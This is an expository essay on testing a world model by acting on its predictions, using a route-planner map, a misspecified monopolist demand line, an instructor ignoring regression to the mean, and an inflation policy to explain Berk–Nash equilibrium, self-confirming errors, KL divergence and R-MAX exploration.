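# Testing a World Model by Acting on Its Predictions

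## What the test asks and how it is run

A world model is a rule, explicit or learned, that gives the probability of each outcome for each action in each situation. A flight simulator contains one, and so does an economist's equation linking a price to sales. Anyone who plans with a world model compares the outcomes it predicts for the available actions and takes the action with the best predicted outcome. The action test is a simple way to examine the model by taking that action, observing what happens, and checking whether the same action still has the best predicted outcome afterwards. It shows whether acting on a model's predictions will produce evidence against the model.

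The phrase "world model" has several meanings. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers who generate video may judge a world model by how its footage looks, while those who train agents by trial and reward judge it by whether it improves performance. The paper treats predicting the next state from the current state and an action as the core of the idea. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robots that handle objects, also calls the definition unsettled but finds a consensus that a world model captures how an environment changes and what actions do to it. Economists use a similar concept. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2016) work with a "subjective model", a family of such prediction rules, one for each possible value of an unknown quantity, such as how steeply sales fall as the price rises.

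A world model predicts what follows from an action and contains no goal. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) writes it as W(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next situation s′ given the present situation s and the action a. The paper uses a separate rule, which depends on the task, for how the agent chooses actions. A road map is a world model in this sense, because it predicts where each road leads and drivers with different destinations can use the same map.

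### The procedure

Take a route planner with a faulty map. A driver lives east of a river and works west of it. The map shows three crossings: Mill Bridge, for a trip of 12 minutes, Station Bridge, for 18, and North Bridge, for 20. Mill Bridge does not exist. There is also a real bridge at the end of Quarry Lane, which would get the driver to work in 9 minutes, but on the map the lane stops at the water. The test runs like this:

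1. Record a prediction for every available action. The planner stores 12, 18 and 20 minutes for the three bridges and "no crossing" for Quarry Lane.
2. Choose the best action according to the model, which is Mill Bridge.
3. Act. The driver sets off for Mill Bridge.
4. Compare the outcome with the prediction for that action. The driver finds a riverbank and no bridge.
5. Refit the model to everything observed so far. The planner deletes Mill Bridge.
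6. Choose again with the refitted model. The planner now recommends Station Bridge, and the procedure returns to step 3.

From then on the driver crosses at Station Bridge every morning, the trip takes about 18 minutes, and nothing contradicts the map. The map still wrongly predicts "no crossing" at Quarry Lane, but the error will never be discovered because the planner never sends anyone there. The procedure therefore found the map's original optimistic error but not its pessimistic one.

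Step 4 uses only one of the predictions recorded in step 1, but the choice in step 2 depends on all of them. A planner that predicted "about 18 minutes" for every route would be accurate each time the driver used Station Bridge, but it couldn't help the driver choose a route. Learned models can have this fault, according to *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026). Training measures a model's error only on the recorded action, while planning compares actions, so a model can reach a low error even if its predictions change little from one action to another.

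A software agent in *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026) runs nearly the same loop as the driver. Its world model is a Python program that predicts the effect of every legal action, and the agent sees these predictions next to its list of options before each decision. After each step, the software checks only the prediction for the action the agent took. If the program wrongly predicts that an action will fail, the agent skips that action and the prediction goes unchecked, as at Quarry Lane.

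For step 4, the planner should decide before the trip what would count as a miss. Otherwise, almost any trip can count as a success. Wang and colleagues' system therefore fixes the criteria for support and for falsification before it runs an experiment. It also allows a third verdict, "inconclusive", for cases where the outcome was ambiguous or the conditions for the test never held. For example, if roadworks had turned the driver back a mile short of the river, the trip would have provided no evidence about Mill Bridge.

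The loop has a close precedent in economics. In *Learning and Model Validation*, Cho and Kasa (2015) study an agent that suspects its model may be wrong and runs a statistical test on it in real time. The agent uses the model to work out the best policy until the model fails the test, then picks another model.

### The prediction check and the stability check

The procedure includes two separate checks. The prediction check, in step 4, tests whether the outcome matches what the model predicted for the action taken. The stability check, in steps 5 and 6, tests whether the model still recommends the same action after being refitted to the data that its own recommendation produced. A model can easily pass one check and fail the other, although Mill Bridge failed both at once.

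Suppose that, with Mill Bridge now gone, the planner estimates each trip's time by adding a delay for every traffic light to the driving time, and assumes the delay is the same all over town. The route over Station Bridge has 14 minutes of driving and four lights, and the route over North Bridge has 19 minutes and one light. With a delay of one minute per light, the planner gets 18 minutes for Station Bridge and 20 for North Bridge, and it predicts that the trip over Station Bridge will take between 13 and 23 minutes. The trip takes 22, so the model passes the prediction check. But the planner then raises its estimate of the delay to two minutes per light, which puts Station Bridge at 22 minutes and North Bridge at 21. It now recommends North Bridge instead, so the model fails the stability check.

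Data about one route changed the prediction for another through a quantity the two routes share. Esponda and Pouzo give a starker example. A monopolist who keeps charging a price of 10 can find, among the demand curves they consider possible, one that exactly matches average sales at that price. Every curve that matches implies that a price of 2 would earn more.

A different planner can keep failing the prediction check while always passing the stability check. This one stores a single time for each route, with a margin of one minute. Station Bridge actually takes 15 minutes in the school holidays and 19 in term, so the stored time settles at about 17 and every trip falls outside the margin. But 17 is still less than the 20 minutes stored for North Bridge, so the planner always recommends Station Bridge.

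That planner has a misspecified model, meaning a family of models in which none matches the true process. No single number can be right for both term and holidays. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the same definition to AI systems, which it treats as agents that fit the best model they can represent, act on it, and learn from the results.

*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) gives a theoretical reason for keeping the two checks separate. Ba distinguishes learning within a model, which means adjusting its unknown quantities, from switching to a different model, which the agent does only when a rival accounts for the data better by a set factor. For the advice to be stable, the model only needs to be the best fit within its own family, which is the idea behind what economists call a Berk–Nash equilibrium. But Ba proved that a model can withstand every possible rival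 only if its predictions come to match the truth exactly for the actions it keeps recommending. Even this stricter standard does not test the model's predictions about Quarry Lane.

### How fast the data count against a model

One look at the river was enough to rule out Mill Bridge, but other errors take weeks to show. The usual measure of the difference between the true probabilities and the model's is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over all possible outcomes, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the model's probability, with each outcome weighted by its true probability.

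Suppose boats hold up traffic at Station Bridge, a drawbridge, on half of all mornings, while the map puts the chance of a delay at 10%. On a delayed morning, the ratio of the true probability to the map's is 0.5/0.1 = 5, with a natural logarithm of 1.61. On a clear morning it is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, with a logarithm of −0.59. Each kind of morning occurs half the time, so the total of the logarithms grows by an average of 0.51 per morning. After ten mornings, five delayed and five clear, the total is 5.1, so the record is about 165 times (e to the power 5.1) as probable under the truth as under the map.

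If the map's probability of a delay had been zero, the ratio on the first delayed morning would have been infinite, and that morning alone would have shown that the map was wrong. Mill Bridge was an error of this kind, because what the driver saw was impossible according to the map.

Esponda and Pouzo use a version of the measure that weights each action by how often the decision maker takes it:

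K = Σ (share of the time spent on action a) × (KL divergence for action a)

A driver who uses Station Bridge every other morning collects evidence about its delays half as fast as one who uses it every morning. An action that nobody takes has a weight of zero, so an error of any size about it adds nothing to K. K equals zero exactly when the model is right about every action the decision maker takes. A map whose only mistake is the missing bridge at Quarry Lane therefore gets a perfect score.

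Refitting favours the model with the lowest K among those on offer, but that model can still be badly wrong. Suppose a planner can choose only between the 10% map and another that puts the chance of a delay at 30%. The second has a divergence of 0.09. The delays over the same ten mornings are about 69 times as probable under the 30% map as under the 10% map. Within a month or so the planner will give the 30% map nearly all the probability, although boats still hold up the traffic on half of all mornings. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of how software agents predict one another's behaviour, notes that a model can hold all the probability and still be "almost arbitrarily incorrect". As a remedy, it describes treating the model as a hypothesis and testing its predicted frequencies against the observed ones. After 100 mornings with 50 delays, the 30% map is off by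 more than four standard errors. This comparison is the prediction check, and it works even when the planner has no better map to switch to.

### Two meanings of "the prediction refutes itself"

At the riverbank, the driver discovered an error that was already in the map. Mill Bridge would have been missing even if the planner had never been switched on.

People also use the phrase in a second sense. Suppose the planner forecasts a clear 18-minute drive over Station Bridge and sends the forecast to a thousand drivers. They all go that way and sit in a jam for 40 minutes. The forecast would have been correct if the planner had not sent it. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* uses this second sense, defining a self-refuting prophecy as one that makes itself less likely by being made, and a self-fulfilling prophecy as the reverse. Chu and colleagues similarly call social settings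 "reflexive" because people's beliefs about the state of things change it. In machine learning, this subject is called performative prediction.

Acting on a prediction exposes an error if the prediction would have been wrong even if nobody had acted on it, and creates an error if the prediction would otherwise have been right.

A model avoids the second kind of trouble if it predicts outcomes conditional on its own use. The planner would then treat each message it could send as an action and predict the result, such as 40 minutes over Station Bridge if a thousand drivers get the recommendation and perhaps 20 if only two hundred do. The jam no longer contradicts the model, because the model predicted it. Such a model can be right even when no announcement could come true. If a report of "clear" sends everyone to Station Bridge and a report of "jammed" sends everyone to North Bridge, both reports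 turn out false, but the model can still correctly predict what follows each one. The conditional model may still be wrong in the ordinary way. It might predict 25 minutes for the jam that takes 40, and sending the message would reveal that error, just as reaching the riverbank revealed that the bridge was missing.

### Four possible results

Here, a model is true if it is right about every action, including those nobody takes. A model passes the action test if it passes both checks. There are therefore four possible results.

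| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| **True model** | The map is correct. Trips go as predicted and the advice settles. | The map is correct, but an unlucky run of trips or a wrong turn makes it look wrong. |
| **False model** | The map lacks the bridge at Quarry Lane, and no trip goes there. | The map shows Mill Bridge, and the driver goes to look for it. |

A statistical check at the usual 5% level rejects a true model one time in twenty. The stability check can also wrongly fail a planner with a good family of maps early on, because the planner changes its advice as it learns how long the lights take. A failed prediction does not show which assumption was wrong. The driver at the riverbank may have a bad map or may have turned left too soon. Chu and colleagues connect this with the Duhem–Quine thesis in the philosophy of science, which holds that a failed prediction counts against a whole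 set of assumptions, so finding the faulty one takes further diagnosis.

A false model is self-refuting if its recommended action produces data that contradict the model or overturn its recommendation. It is self-confirming if it agrees with all the data its recommended actions produce. As long as the driver follows a self-confirming model's advice, those data look just like the data a true model would produce. Whether a false map is self-refuting or self-confirming depends on the errand as well as the map. For example, a courier using the driver's map to take a parcel to the quarry would find the missing bridge on the first delivery.

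## When a false model refutes itself

The courier found the missing bridge because the parcel had to go to the quarry. A false model can also be exposed without a new errand, if the data from each action it recommends keep favouring a different action. Economists have a theory of when this happens to a decision maker who plans with a misspecified model, refits it by Bayes' rule after every outcome, and never considers models outside the family it started with.

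### Berk–Nash equilibrium

In this theory a strategy is the share of the time that the decision maker gives to each action, and a belief is a set of probabilities over the models in the family. Esponda and Pouzo define a strategy as a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

1. Given the belief, no action has a better expected payoff than the actions the strategy uses.
2. The belief gives probability only to the models with the lowest K, the KL divergence weighted by how often the strategy takes each action.

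An ordinary Nash equilibrium has the same first condition but requires the belief to be correct. The weaker second condition comes from the statistician Robert Berk, who showed in 1966 that when no model in the family is true, Bayesian beliefs concentrate on the best-fitting models, as the planner's did on the 30% drawbridge map.

The two conditions depend on each other because the strategy determines which data come in, the data determine which models fit best, and those models determine which strategy looks best. At an equilibrium, the strategy that looks best is the one already in use, so it would pass the stability check even with unlimited data.

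Esponda and Pouzo proved that at least one equilibrium exists, possibly one that mixes several actions, when the numbers of actions and outcomes are finite and the family of models meets some technical conditions. The unknown quantities must lie in a closed and bounded range, and the predictions must vary continuously with them. If a model gives a possible event zero probability, the family must also contain models arbitrarily close to it that don't.

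They show that without that last condition, an equilibrium may not exist. An agent chooses between A, which actually succeeds a quarter of the time, and B, which succeeds three quarters of the time. It considers only two models. In the first, A never succeeds and B succeeds three quarters of the time. In the second, both succeed a quarter of the time. The payoffs make A the better choice under the first model and B the better choice under the second. If the agent uses A any positive fraction of the time, it sees successes that are impossible under the first model, so the second model fits best and B is the better choice. But if the agent uses only B, the first model fits perfectly and A is the better choice. No strategy, pure or mixed, is therefore an equilibrium. The agent's behavior can still settle, because a single success with A permanently rules out the first model. From then on the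 agent uses B, expecting it to succeed a quarter of the time, when it actually succeeds three quarters of the time.

An equilibrium can exist without anyone reaching it. Esponda and Pouzo's main theorem assumes that behaviour converges and proves only that the limit must then be an equilibrium. A later survey, *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026), gives the version for single actions: if a decision maker's actions converge to one action, then taking that action every time is an equilibrium. This result is most useful for showing that actions never converge, which follows if no single action is an equilibrium.

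Proving that behaviour settles requires more assumptions. In Esponda and Pouzo's partial converse, the decision maker may start from a suitable belief and make mistakes that vanish over time. The result also requires all the best-fitting models to make the same predictions for the actions in use. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) proved convergence for problems in which actions vary continuously and a single number summarises the belief.

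### A monopolist with the wrong demand line

Esponda and Pouzo's main example has no single action that is an equilibrium. Each day a firm without competitors sets a price of either 2 or 10 and sees how much it sells. It has no costs, so it wants to maximize revenue. True average daily sales are 34 at a price of 2 and 2 at a price of 10. Average revenue is 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one, so the firm should always charge 2.

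The firm doesn't know these averages. It believes that sales at price x equal a − bx plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, that a lies between 33 and 40, and that b lies between 3 and 3.5. The only straight line through both true averages is 42 − 4x. The model is misspecified because 42 and 4 are both outside the ranges the firm considers possible.

Suppose the firm charges 2 every day. To match average sales of 34, it needs a − 2b = 34, and the only permitted pair is a = 40 and b = 3. This line predicts average sales exactly at a price of 2, but it also predicts sales of 10 at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so the firm raises its price.

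If the firm instead charges 10 every day, the permitted lines that match its average sales of 2 run from 33 − 3.1x to 37 − 3.5x. These lines predict sales of 26.8 to 30 at the low price, which would bring in at least 53.6. The firm currently earns 20, so it cuts its price.

So the data collected at either price lead the model to reject that price. The low price is correct but still fails the stability check, because the flawed model can fit sales at a price of 2 only by overestimating sales at 10.

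That leaves mixtures. Let s be the share of days on which the firm charges 10. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the KL divergence is half the squared difference between their averages, so the weighted divergence is

K = ½(1 − s)(34 − (a − 2b))² + ½s(2 − (a − 10b))²

A firm that uses both prices must expect the same revenue from each. Setting 2(a − 2b) equal to 10(a − 10b) gives a = 12b. When s is small, the best fit has a at its upper limit of 40, and minimising K over b gives

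b = (3 + 92s) / (1 + 24s)

With a = 40, prices of 2 and 10 bring in equal revenue only if b = 10/3, which the formula gives when s = 1/36. The only Berk–Nash equilibrium is therefore to charge 2 on 35 days out of 36 and 10 on the remaining day, while believing that demand is 40 − 3.33x.

| Share of days at price 10 | Best-fitting line | Predicted sales at 2 and at 10 | Predicted revenue at 2 and at 10 | Recommended price |
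|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 − 3x | 34 and 10 | 68 and 100 | 10 |
| 1/36 | 40 − 3.33x | 33.3 and 6.7 | 66.7 and 66.7 | Either |
| 1/2 | 39 − 3.5x | 32 and 4 | 64 and 40 | 2 |
| 1 | 33 − 3.1x to 37 − 3.5x | 26.8 to 30, and 2 | 53.6 to 60, and 20 | 2 |
| True averages | 42 − 4x | 34 and 2 | 68 and 20 | 2 |

### Prices that never settle

The example is based on Nyarko (1991), *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*. According to Esponda and Pouzo, Nyarko showed that the price converges to the best monopoly price when the monopolist's model is correctly specified, but never converges when the model is misspecified.

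The cycle is easy to follow by hand if we leave out the noise and the firm adopts the best-fitting line each evening. On day 1 it charges 2, sells 34 and fits 40 − 3x. On day 2 it charges 10, expecting to sell 10, and sells 2. With one day at each price, the best fit is 39 − 3.5x, so the firm goes back to 2. As more days at the low price come in, the single day at 10 carries less weight in the fit, and the estimated slope falls from 3.5 towards 3. After about five weeks it drops below 3.33 and the high price looks better again, so the firm tries it and again sells less than expected. This repeats indefinitely, with the firm charging 10 roughly once every 36 days.

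The equilibrium mixture describes how often the firm charges each price over the long run, since the firm never chooses its price at random. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, were the first to prove that these frequencies can converge when the actions themselves don't, including in some of Nyarko's examples. They study how the share s changes over time. In the monopolist's case, s rises whenever it is below 1/36, because the firm then charges 10, and falls whenever it is above, because the firm then charges 2. It converges to 1/36 with probability one. The paper also gives examples in which even the frequencies don't converge.

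The cycle lowers average revenue only slightly, to 66.7 a day, compared with 68 for a firm that always charges 2. The size of the loss depends on the payoffs, however, and the same pattern would do much more harm if each of a planner's occasional experiments caused a bridge to collapse.

### A stable mixture with false predictions

The 35-to-1 mixture passes the stability check as a long-run strategy. Refitting the model to the data this mixture produces gives the line 40 − 3.33x again, and under that line the two prices are equally good. Any other split would also be optimal under that line, but refitting to its data would give a different line.

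The model does, however, fail the prediction check within about one round of the cycle. The line predicts sales of 33.3 at the low price and 6.7 at the high price, where the true averages are 34 and 2. If the real noise has the standard deviation of 1 that the firm assumes, sales on a typical day at the high price fall 4.7 standard deviations below the prediction. Under the firm's model, the chance of sales that low is less than one in half a million. The error at the low price is much smaller, but after 36 days at that price the average is off by four standard errors.

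The model would pass if the firm checked only its average revenue. Over 36 days, it underestimates revenue by 2 × 0.67 on each of the 35 cheap days and overestimates it by 10 × 4.67 on the expensive one. Each total is 46.7, so the errors cancel, and average revenue is 66.7, exactly as the model predicts. With a stuck at its limit, refitting can adjust only the slope, and the best slope makes the errors in sales, multiplied by price, add up to zero. These products are the errors in revenue, so refitting makes the model match average revenue. The check therefore needs a feature of the data that refitting doesn't force the model to match, such as sales at each price separately.

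The same thing can happen when behaviour settles on a fixed rule. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor sees a student's first performance, praises or criticises it, and then sees a second. The two performances are independent, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and feedback has no effect. The instructor wants the second performance to be good, but giving insincere feedback harms the instructor's reputation. The instructor's model ignores regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. It predicts that the second performance will equal the first plus some effect of the feedback.

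Criticism mostly follows poor performances, and students usually do better after those, so criticism seems to help. By the same reasoning, praise seems to do harm. If insincere feedback carries a penalty of about 1.8 times the student's distance from the average, the equilibrium is to criticise everyone who scores below +1, which is about 84% of students. The instructor then credits criticism with an improvement of 0.29. This prediction is right on average for the students who are criticised, but it is badly wrong once the instructor sorts them by first performance. The model predicts that a student who scored −2 will score −1.71 next time, but such students actually average 0.

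Neither the firm nor the instructor would run such a check because, as Esponda and Pouzo note, agents in this literature never consider that their model might be wrong. Ba's agent, who can switch to a rival model, would soon abandon the monopolist's family of models. Over one 36-day round, a typical sales record is more than 100 million times as probable under the true line as under 40 − 3.33x. Ba also proved that if some rival can replace a model, so can some rivals that make almost the same predictions, such as a blend of the current model with a little of the true one.

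### Berk–Nash rationalizability

An equilibrium describes behaviour that has settled, and when a learner's behaviour keeps changing, working out where it goes can take difficult mathematics. *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) offers a way to narrow down long-run behaviour without knowing whether it converges.

They begin with a set of actions and ask which actions it can justify. An action counts as justified if it is optimal under some belief that best fits the data from some mixture of actions in the set. In symbols, with F(μ) for the actions that are optimal under belief μ and Θ(σ) for the models that best fit the data from mixture σ:

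Γ(A) = {a : a is in F(μ) for some σ on A and some μ on Θ(σ)}

A set of actions A is self-justified if it justifies all its members, meaning that A is contained in Γ(A). The rationalizable actions are the largest self-justified set. We can find them by starting with every available action, deleting those that the set doesn't justify, and repeating with what remains. Suppose a shop has a low, a middle and a high price, and no sales data could make the high price look best. The first round deletes the high price. If only data from the high price could have made the low price look best, the second round deletes the low price too, leaving only the middle price.

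Esponda and Pouzo proved that, with probability one, every action a learner takes infinitely often is in this set. If the set contains only one action, the learner's behaviour converges to it. If it contains several, the learner may settle on one or switch among them forever. *Epistemic Traps* uses the same set to study language models.

For the monopolist, data from a price of 2 justify charging 10 instead, and data from a price of 10 justify charging 2. Because each price is justified by data from the other, both are rationalizable and the method excludes nothing. Rationalizability only bounds behaviour, and the bound can be loose. If the firm allowed a to reach 42 and b to reach 4, its family of models would include the true one, and by Nyarko's result the price would settle at 2. The rationalizable set would still contain both prices, because data from the low price alone can't rule out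 the line 40 − 3x, under which the best price is 10.

The method gives a definite answer if the original firm, with its original limits on a and b, can also charge 6. Suppose true average sales at that price are 18, which is on the line 42 − 4x. Every line the firm considers possible makes 6 the most profitable of the three prices. For example, the extreme line 40 − 3x predicts a revenue of 132 at a price of 6, 100 at 10 and 68 at 2. The first round of deletion therefore leaves only 6. The firm charges 6 every day and finds a permitted line that predicts sales of exactly 18, so it passes both checks, even though it is using the same false family of lines with which it could never settle on 2 or 10. Whether a false model refutes itself therefore depends on which actions are available as well as on what is wrong with the model.

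### What cycling reveals about the error

In this problem, an observer who knew that the firm's price would go up and down forever could correctly infer that its model is wrong. A finite record is weaker evidence, because a firm with a good model also changes its price while it learns. A long stretch at one price can also mislead by making the price look settled. Suppose the previous owner had charged 10 for the first 100 days and left the firm the sales records. The firm would then charge 2 for about the next 3,500 days, or more than nine years, before trying 10 again. It takes that long for the share of days at the high price to fall to 1/36.

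Endless switching can also happen when actions don't affect the data. Esponda and Pouzo describe an example of Berk's in which someone watches a fair coin and considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 25% or 75% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by three, and each tail divides them by three. The belief swings forever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other. Someone betting on the tosses would keep changing sides, even though the bets don't affect the coin. The family is false here too, but the switching happens because two wrong models fit equally well.

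Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack showed in 2017 that patience can also keep an agent with a misspecified model from settling. A patient agent may see a lasting benefit in experimenting and so keep changing its actions, where an agent that cared only about the next payoff would settle. With several learners, play can fail to settle even though each learner understands the rules of the game. Esponda and Pouzo find that each learner still makes a false assumption in that case, because it treats the others' behaviour as fixed while they are all adapting.

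Cycling is even less informative about which part of a model is wrong. Esponda and colleagues list a range of sellers' errors that economists have studied, such as leaving competitors' prices out of the demand estimate or assuming that demand responds to price in the same proportion everywhere. A seller whose price goes up and down can't tell from that alone whether the model contains one of these errors or a limit set too low.

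The monopolist's family of models has two limits that exclude the truth, one on a and one on b, and the cycle doesn't show which one matters. If the firm raises the limit on b from 3.5 to the true value of 4, the equilibrium doesn't change. The firm still charges 10 on one day in 36 and still believes 40 − 3.33x, because the old limit on b had no effect on that fit.

The cycle at least supplies sales figures for both prices. An analyst who wasn't committed to the firm's limits could compare sales of 34 and 2, compute a slope of 4, and see that both limits were wrong.

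Suppose instead that the firm leaves the limit on b at 3.5 and raises the limit on a to 42. The line 41 − 3.5x becomes available. It correctly predicts sales of 34 at a price of 2, for a revenue of 68, and predicts sales of 6 at a price of 10, for a revenue of 60. The firm can now charge the low price forever, even though its slope is still wrong and it expects to sell three times as much at the high price as it really would.

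## When a false model confirms itself

The firm that can now charge 2 forever has the wrong slope in its demand line, and its sales will never reveal the mistake. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced the term in 1993 for games in which players see only the moves that others actually make. Pierpaolo Battigalli independently reached the same idea in 1987, as Formenti recounts in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026).

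In Esponda and Pouzo's version, the strategy must be optimal given the agent's belief, as in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but the belief must give each outcome its true probability for every action the strategy uses. K must therefore be zero, not just as low as the family of models allows. The monopolist that charged 10 on one day in 36 doesn't qualify, because its line was wrong at both prices. The firm with the line 41 − 3.5x does, because it always charges 2 and its line is exactly right at that price.

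The agent can stay wrong about actions it never takes, as long as none of them looks better to it than the ones it uses. For example, two players in a game can hold contradictory beliefs about what a third would do if given a turn, and they won't find out who was wrong if the third never gets one.

The agent can end up in this position even if its family of models includes the true one. Esponda and Pouzo proved that correct beliefs about every action also require a property they call strong identification. Models that fit the data equally well must make the same predictions for every action, including those the agent never takes. The driver's planner lacks this property, because trips over Station Bridge fit a map with a bridge at Quarry Lane just as well as a map without one.

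A self-confirming model also differs from a self-fulfilling forecast, which comes true because people act on it. The map's prediction about Quarry Lane stays false however long the driver follows the map.

### Optimistic and pessimistic errors

Suppose an agent chooses in each round between a safe option that pays 0.5 and a risky one that pays 1 if it wins and nothing if it loses. The agent's model gives the risky option a 60% chance of winning, but the true chance is 40%. Under the model, the risky option has an expected payoff of 0.6, which is more than 0.5, so the agent chooses it and starts collecting evidence about how often it wins.

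Each loss is 1.5 times as probable under the true chance as under the model, and each win is 1.5 times as probable under the model. The KL divergence is therefore

0.6 × ln 1.5 − 0.4 × ln 1.5 = 0.081 per try.

In 1995 the statisticians Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery recommended treating odds of 20 to 1 as strong evidence. The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so at the average rate the evidence against the model reaches that level after about 37 tries. The agent gets 0.1 less per try, on average, than it would from the safe option, which adds up to 3.7 over those tries.

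If the numbers are reversed, the model gives the risky option a 40% chance and the true chance is 60%. The agent takes the safe option and receives 0.5, just as the model predicted. It does the same in every later round, so it never gets evidence against the model. It loses an average of 0.1 per round, or 100 over 1,000 rounds.

Not every optimistic error leads to a test, and not every pessimistic one prevents it. What matters is whether the predicted payoff is higher than 0.5:

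| Predicted chance of winning | True chance | Does the agent try it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | Yes | The agent discovers the error at a limited cost |
| 40% | 60% | No | The error lasts and costs 0.1 per round |
| 45% | 10% | No | The error lasts but costs nothing |
| 60% | 70% | Yes | The agent discovers that the option is better than predicted |

The second row is the only one with a lasting loss, for a reason that applies generally. Suppose a model is right about the current action, but some untried action is truly better. The model ranks the untried action no higher than the current one, so it must underestimate the untried action's payoff. An error that survives and reduces the agent's payoff is therefore pessimistic. By the same reasoning, the firm's remaining error is harmless. Its line overestimates revenue at a price of 10, but the firm should charge 2 anyway.

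Ba found a similar asymmetry in a model of investors who choose between risky assets and a safe one. Extremely pessimistic investors stay out of the market and never see the returns that would change their minds, whereas extremely optimistic investors buy, see the returns, and correct their beliefs. Mild optimism can survive, however, because an investor who overrates the market as a whole can underrate each asset by just enough that the two errors cancel and the predicted returns match the observed ones.

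Bad luck can also turn a correct belief into a lasting pessimistic error. Suppose the risky option wins 60% of the time. The agent considers only 60% and 40% possible, and starts with odds of 20 to 1 in favour of 60%. If losses ever outnumber wins by eight, the agent will consider 40% more likely and switch permanently to the safe option. The chance that this ever happens is (2/3)⁸, or about 4%. Esponda and Pouzo note that economists have long known that an agent may even be right to stop, if it expects to lose more from further experiments than it would gain.

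### What exploration guarantees and what it costs

A planner can protect itself from pessimistic errors by assuming the best about anything it hasn't tried enough. Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz built an algorithm on this idea in 2002, called R-MAX, for an agent that moves among a finite number of situations. It works like this:

1. Mark every action in every situation as unknown, and assume that an unknown action earns the highest possible reward from then on.
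2. Make the best plan under these assumptions and follow it.
3. After trying an action m times in a situation, replace the assumption with the observed frequencies of what followed.
4. Plan again with the updated model.

Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that, with high probability, the agent's average reward comes close to the best achievable within a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of situations and actions. Their argument divides the agent's steps into stretches. In some stretches, the plan is unlikely to reach anything unknown. The model is then accurate about nearly everything the agent will meet and overestimates the reward from the rest, so the plan with the highest predicted reward must be close to the true best. In the other stretches, the plan has a fair chance of reaching an unknown action. There can't be many of these stretches, because each action stays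 unknown for only m tries in each situation.

A planner running R-MAX would send the driver down Quarry Lane, which would mean a few detours if there were no bridge. The losses from exploring grow in larger problems. Measuring an unknown chance of winning to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 tries. If the risky option truly wins 40% of the time, those tries lose 38.5 in payoff. For an agent with 1,000 situations and ten actions in each, measuring every action that precisely takes about 3.85 million tries.

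An agent can lose less on a trial if it only needs to know whether its chance of winning is 40% or 60%. Suppose it stops as soon as wins and losses differ by eight. The trial then takes 37 tries on average and gives the wrong answer less than 4% of the time. If the agent's pessimistic model was right, the trial reduces its earnings by about 3.7. If the model was wrong, the agent usually earns an extra 0.1 in every later round. An agent that sees a 5% chance that its model is wrong needs a little over 700 rounds ahead of it for the trial to be worthwhile.

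These calculations and the R-MAX guarantee both assume that the agent can recover from a bad try. An agent that assumes the best about untested ice will walk onto it, and may not recover if the ice breaks.

### A government that keeps inflation too high

Exploration can also fail because the agent tries the right action too briefly. This happens in an example that Esponda and Pouzo take from Thomas Sargent's 1999 book *The Conquest of American Inflation*. Each period a government sets a target for inflation, and actual inflation equals the target plus a random shock. Unemployment follows

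unemployment = u* − λ × (inflation − the public's forecast of inflation) + a random shock.

Let u* be 5 and λ be 0.5. Each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by half a point, while inflation the public expected has no effect. The public understands the policy, so its forecast equals the target, and unemployment averages 5% whatever the target is. The government wants to minimise the sum of unemployment squared and inflation squared, so its best lasting policy is zero inflation.

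But the government's model leaves out the public's forecast. It assumes

unemployment = θ₁ − θ₂ × inflation + a random shock,

and estimates θ₁ and θ₂ from the data. The policy it settles on follows in three steps.

1. *Fit.* If the target and the public's forecast are both x, the true equation becomes unemployment = (5 + 0.5x) − 0.5 × inflation, plus the shock. That is a straight line of the kind the government assumes, so its model fits perfectly with θ₁ = 5 + 0.5x and θ₂ = 0.5.
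2. *Choose.* The government picks the x that minimises (θ₁ − θ₂x)² + x², which is x = θ₁θ₂/(1 + θ₂²).
3. *Combine.* Putting the fitted values into this formula gives x = 2 + 0.2x, so x = 2.5.

At a target of 2.5, the fitted line is 6.25 − 0.5 × inflation. It correctly predicts average unemployment of 5%. It also gets the effect of the shocks right, because a shock to inflation is a surprise and moves unemployment by half as much in the other direction. The model therefore passes the prediction check. It also passes the stability check, because refitting gives the same line and the same target.

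The line also predicts unemployment of 6.25% at zero inflation. Under the government's criterion, where lower is better, that would score 39.1, compared with 31.25 for the current policy. The true score for lasting zero inflation is 25.

Suppose a sceptical minister persuades the government to try zero inflation. In the first period the public still expects 2.5%, so inflation is 2.5 points lower than expected and unemployment rises to 6.25%, exactly as the model predicted. If the government stopped the experiment there, it would have raised unemployment and become more confident in a false model.

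If it persists until the public expects zero, unemployment returns to 5% while the model still predicts 6.25%. With unemployment shocks that have a standard deviation of one point, the evidence against the old line passes 20 to 1 in about four periods, and the model now fails the prediction check.

What happens next depends on which data the government keeps. If inflation shocks also have a standard deviation of one point, a line fitted to equal amounts of data from the settled periods at 2.5% and at zero has a slope of about −0.2. The recommended target drops to about 1%, so the model fails the stability check as well. But if the government discards the old data and refits to the new, it gets the line 5 − 0.5 × inflation, which implies a target of 2%. Once the public expects that, the next refit raises the target to 2.4%, then 2.48%, and policy gradually returns to 2.5%.

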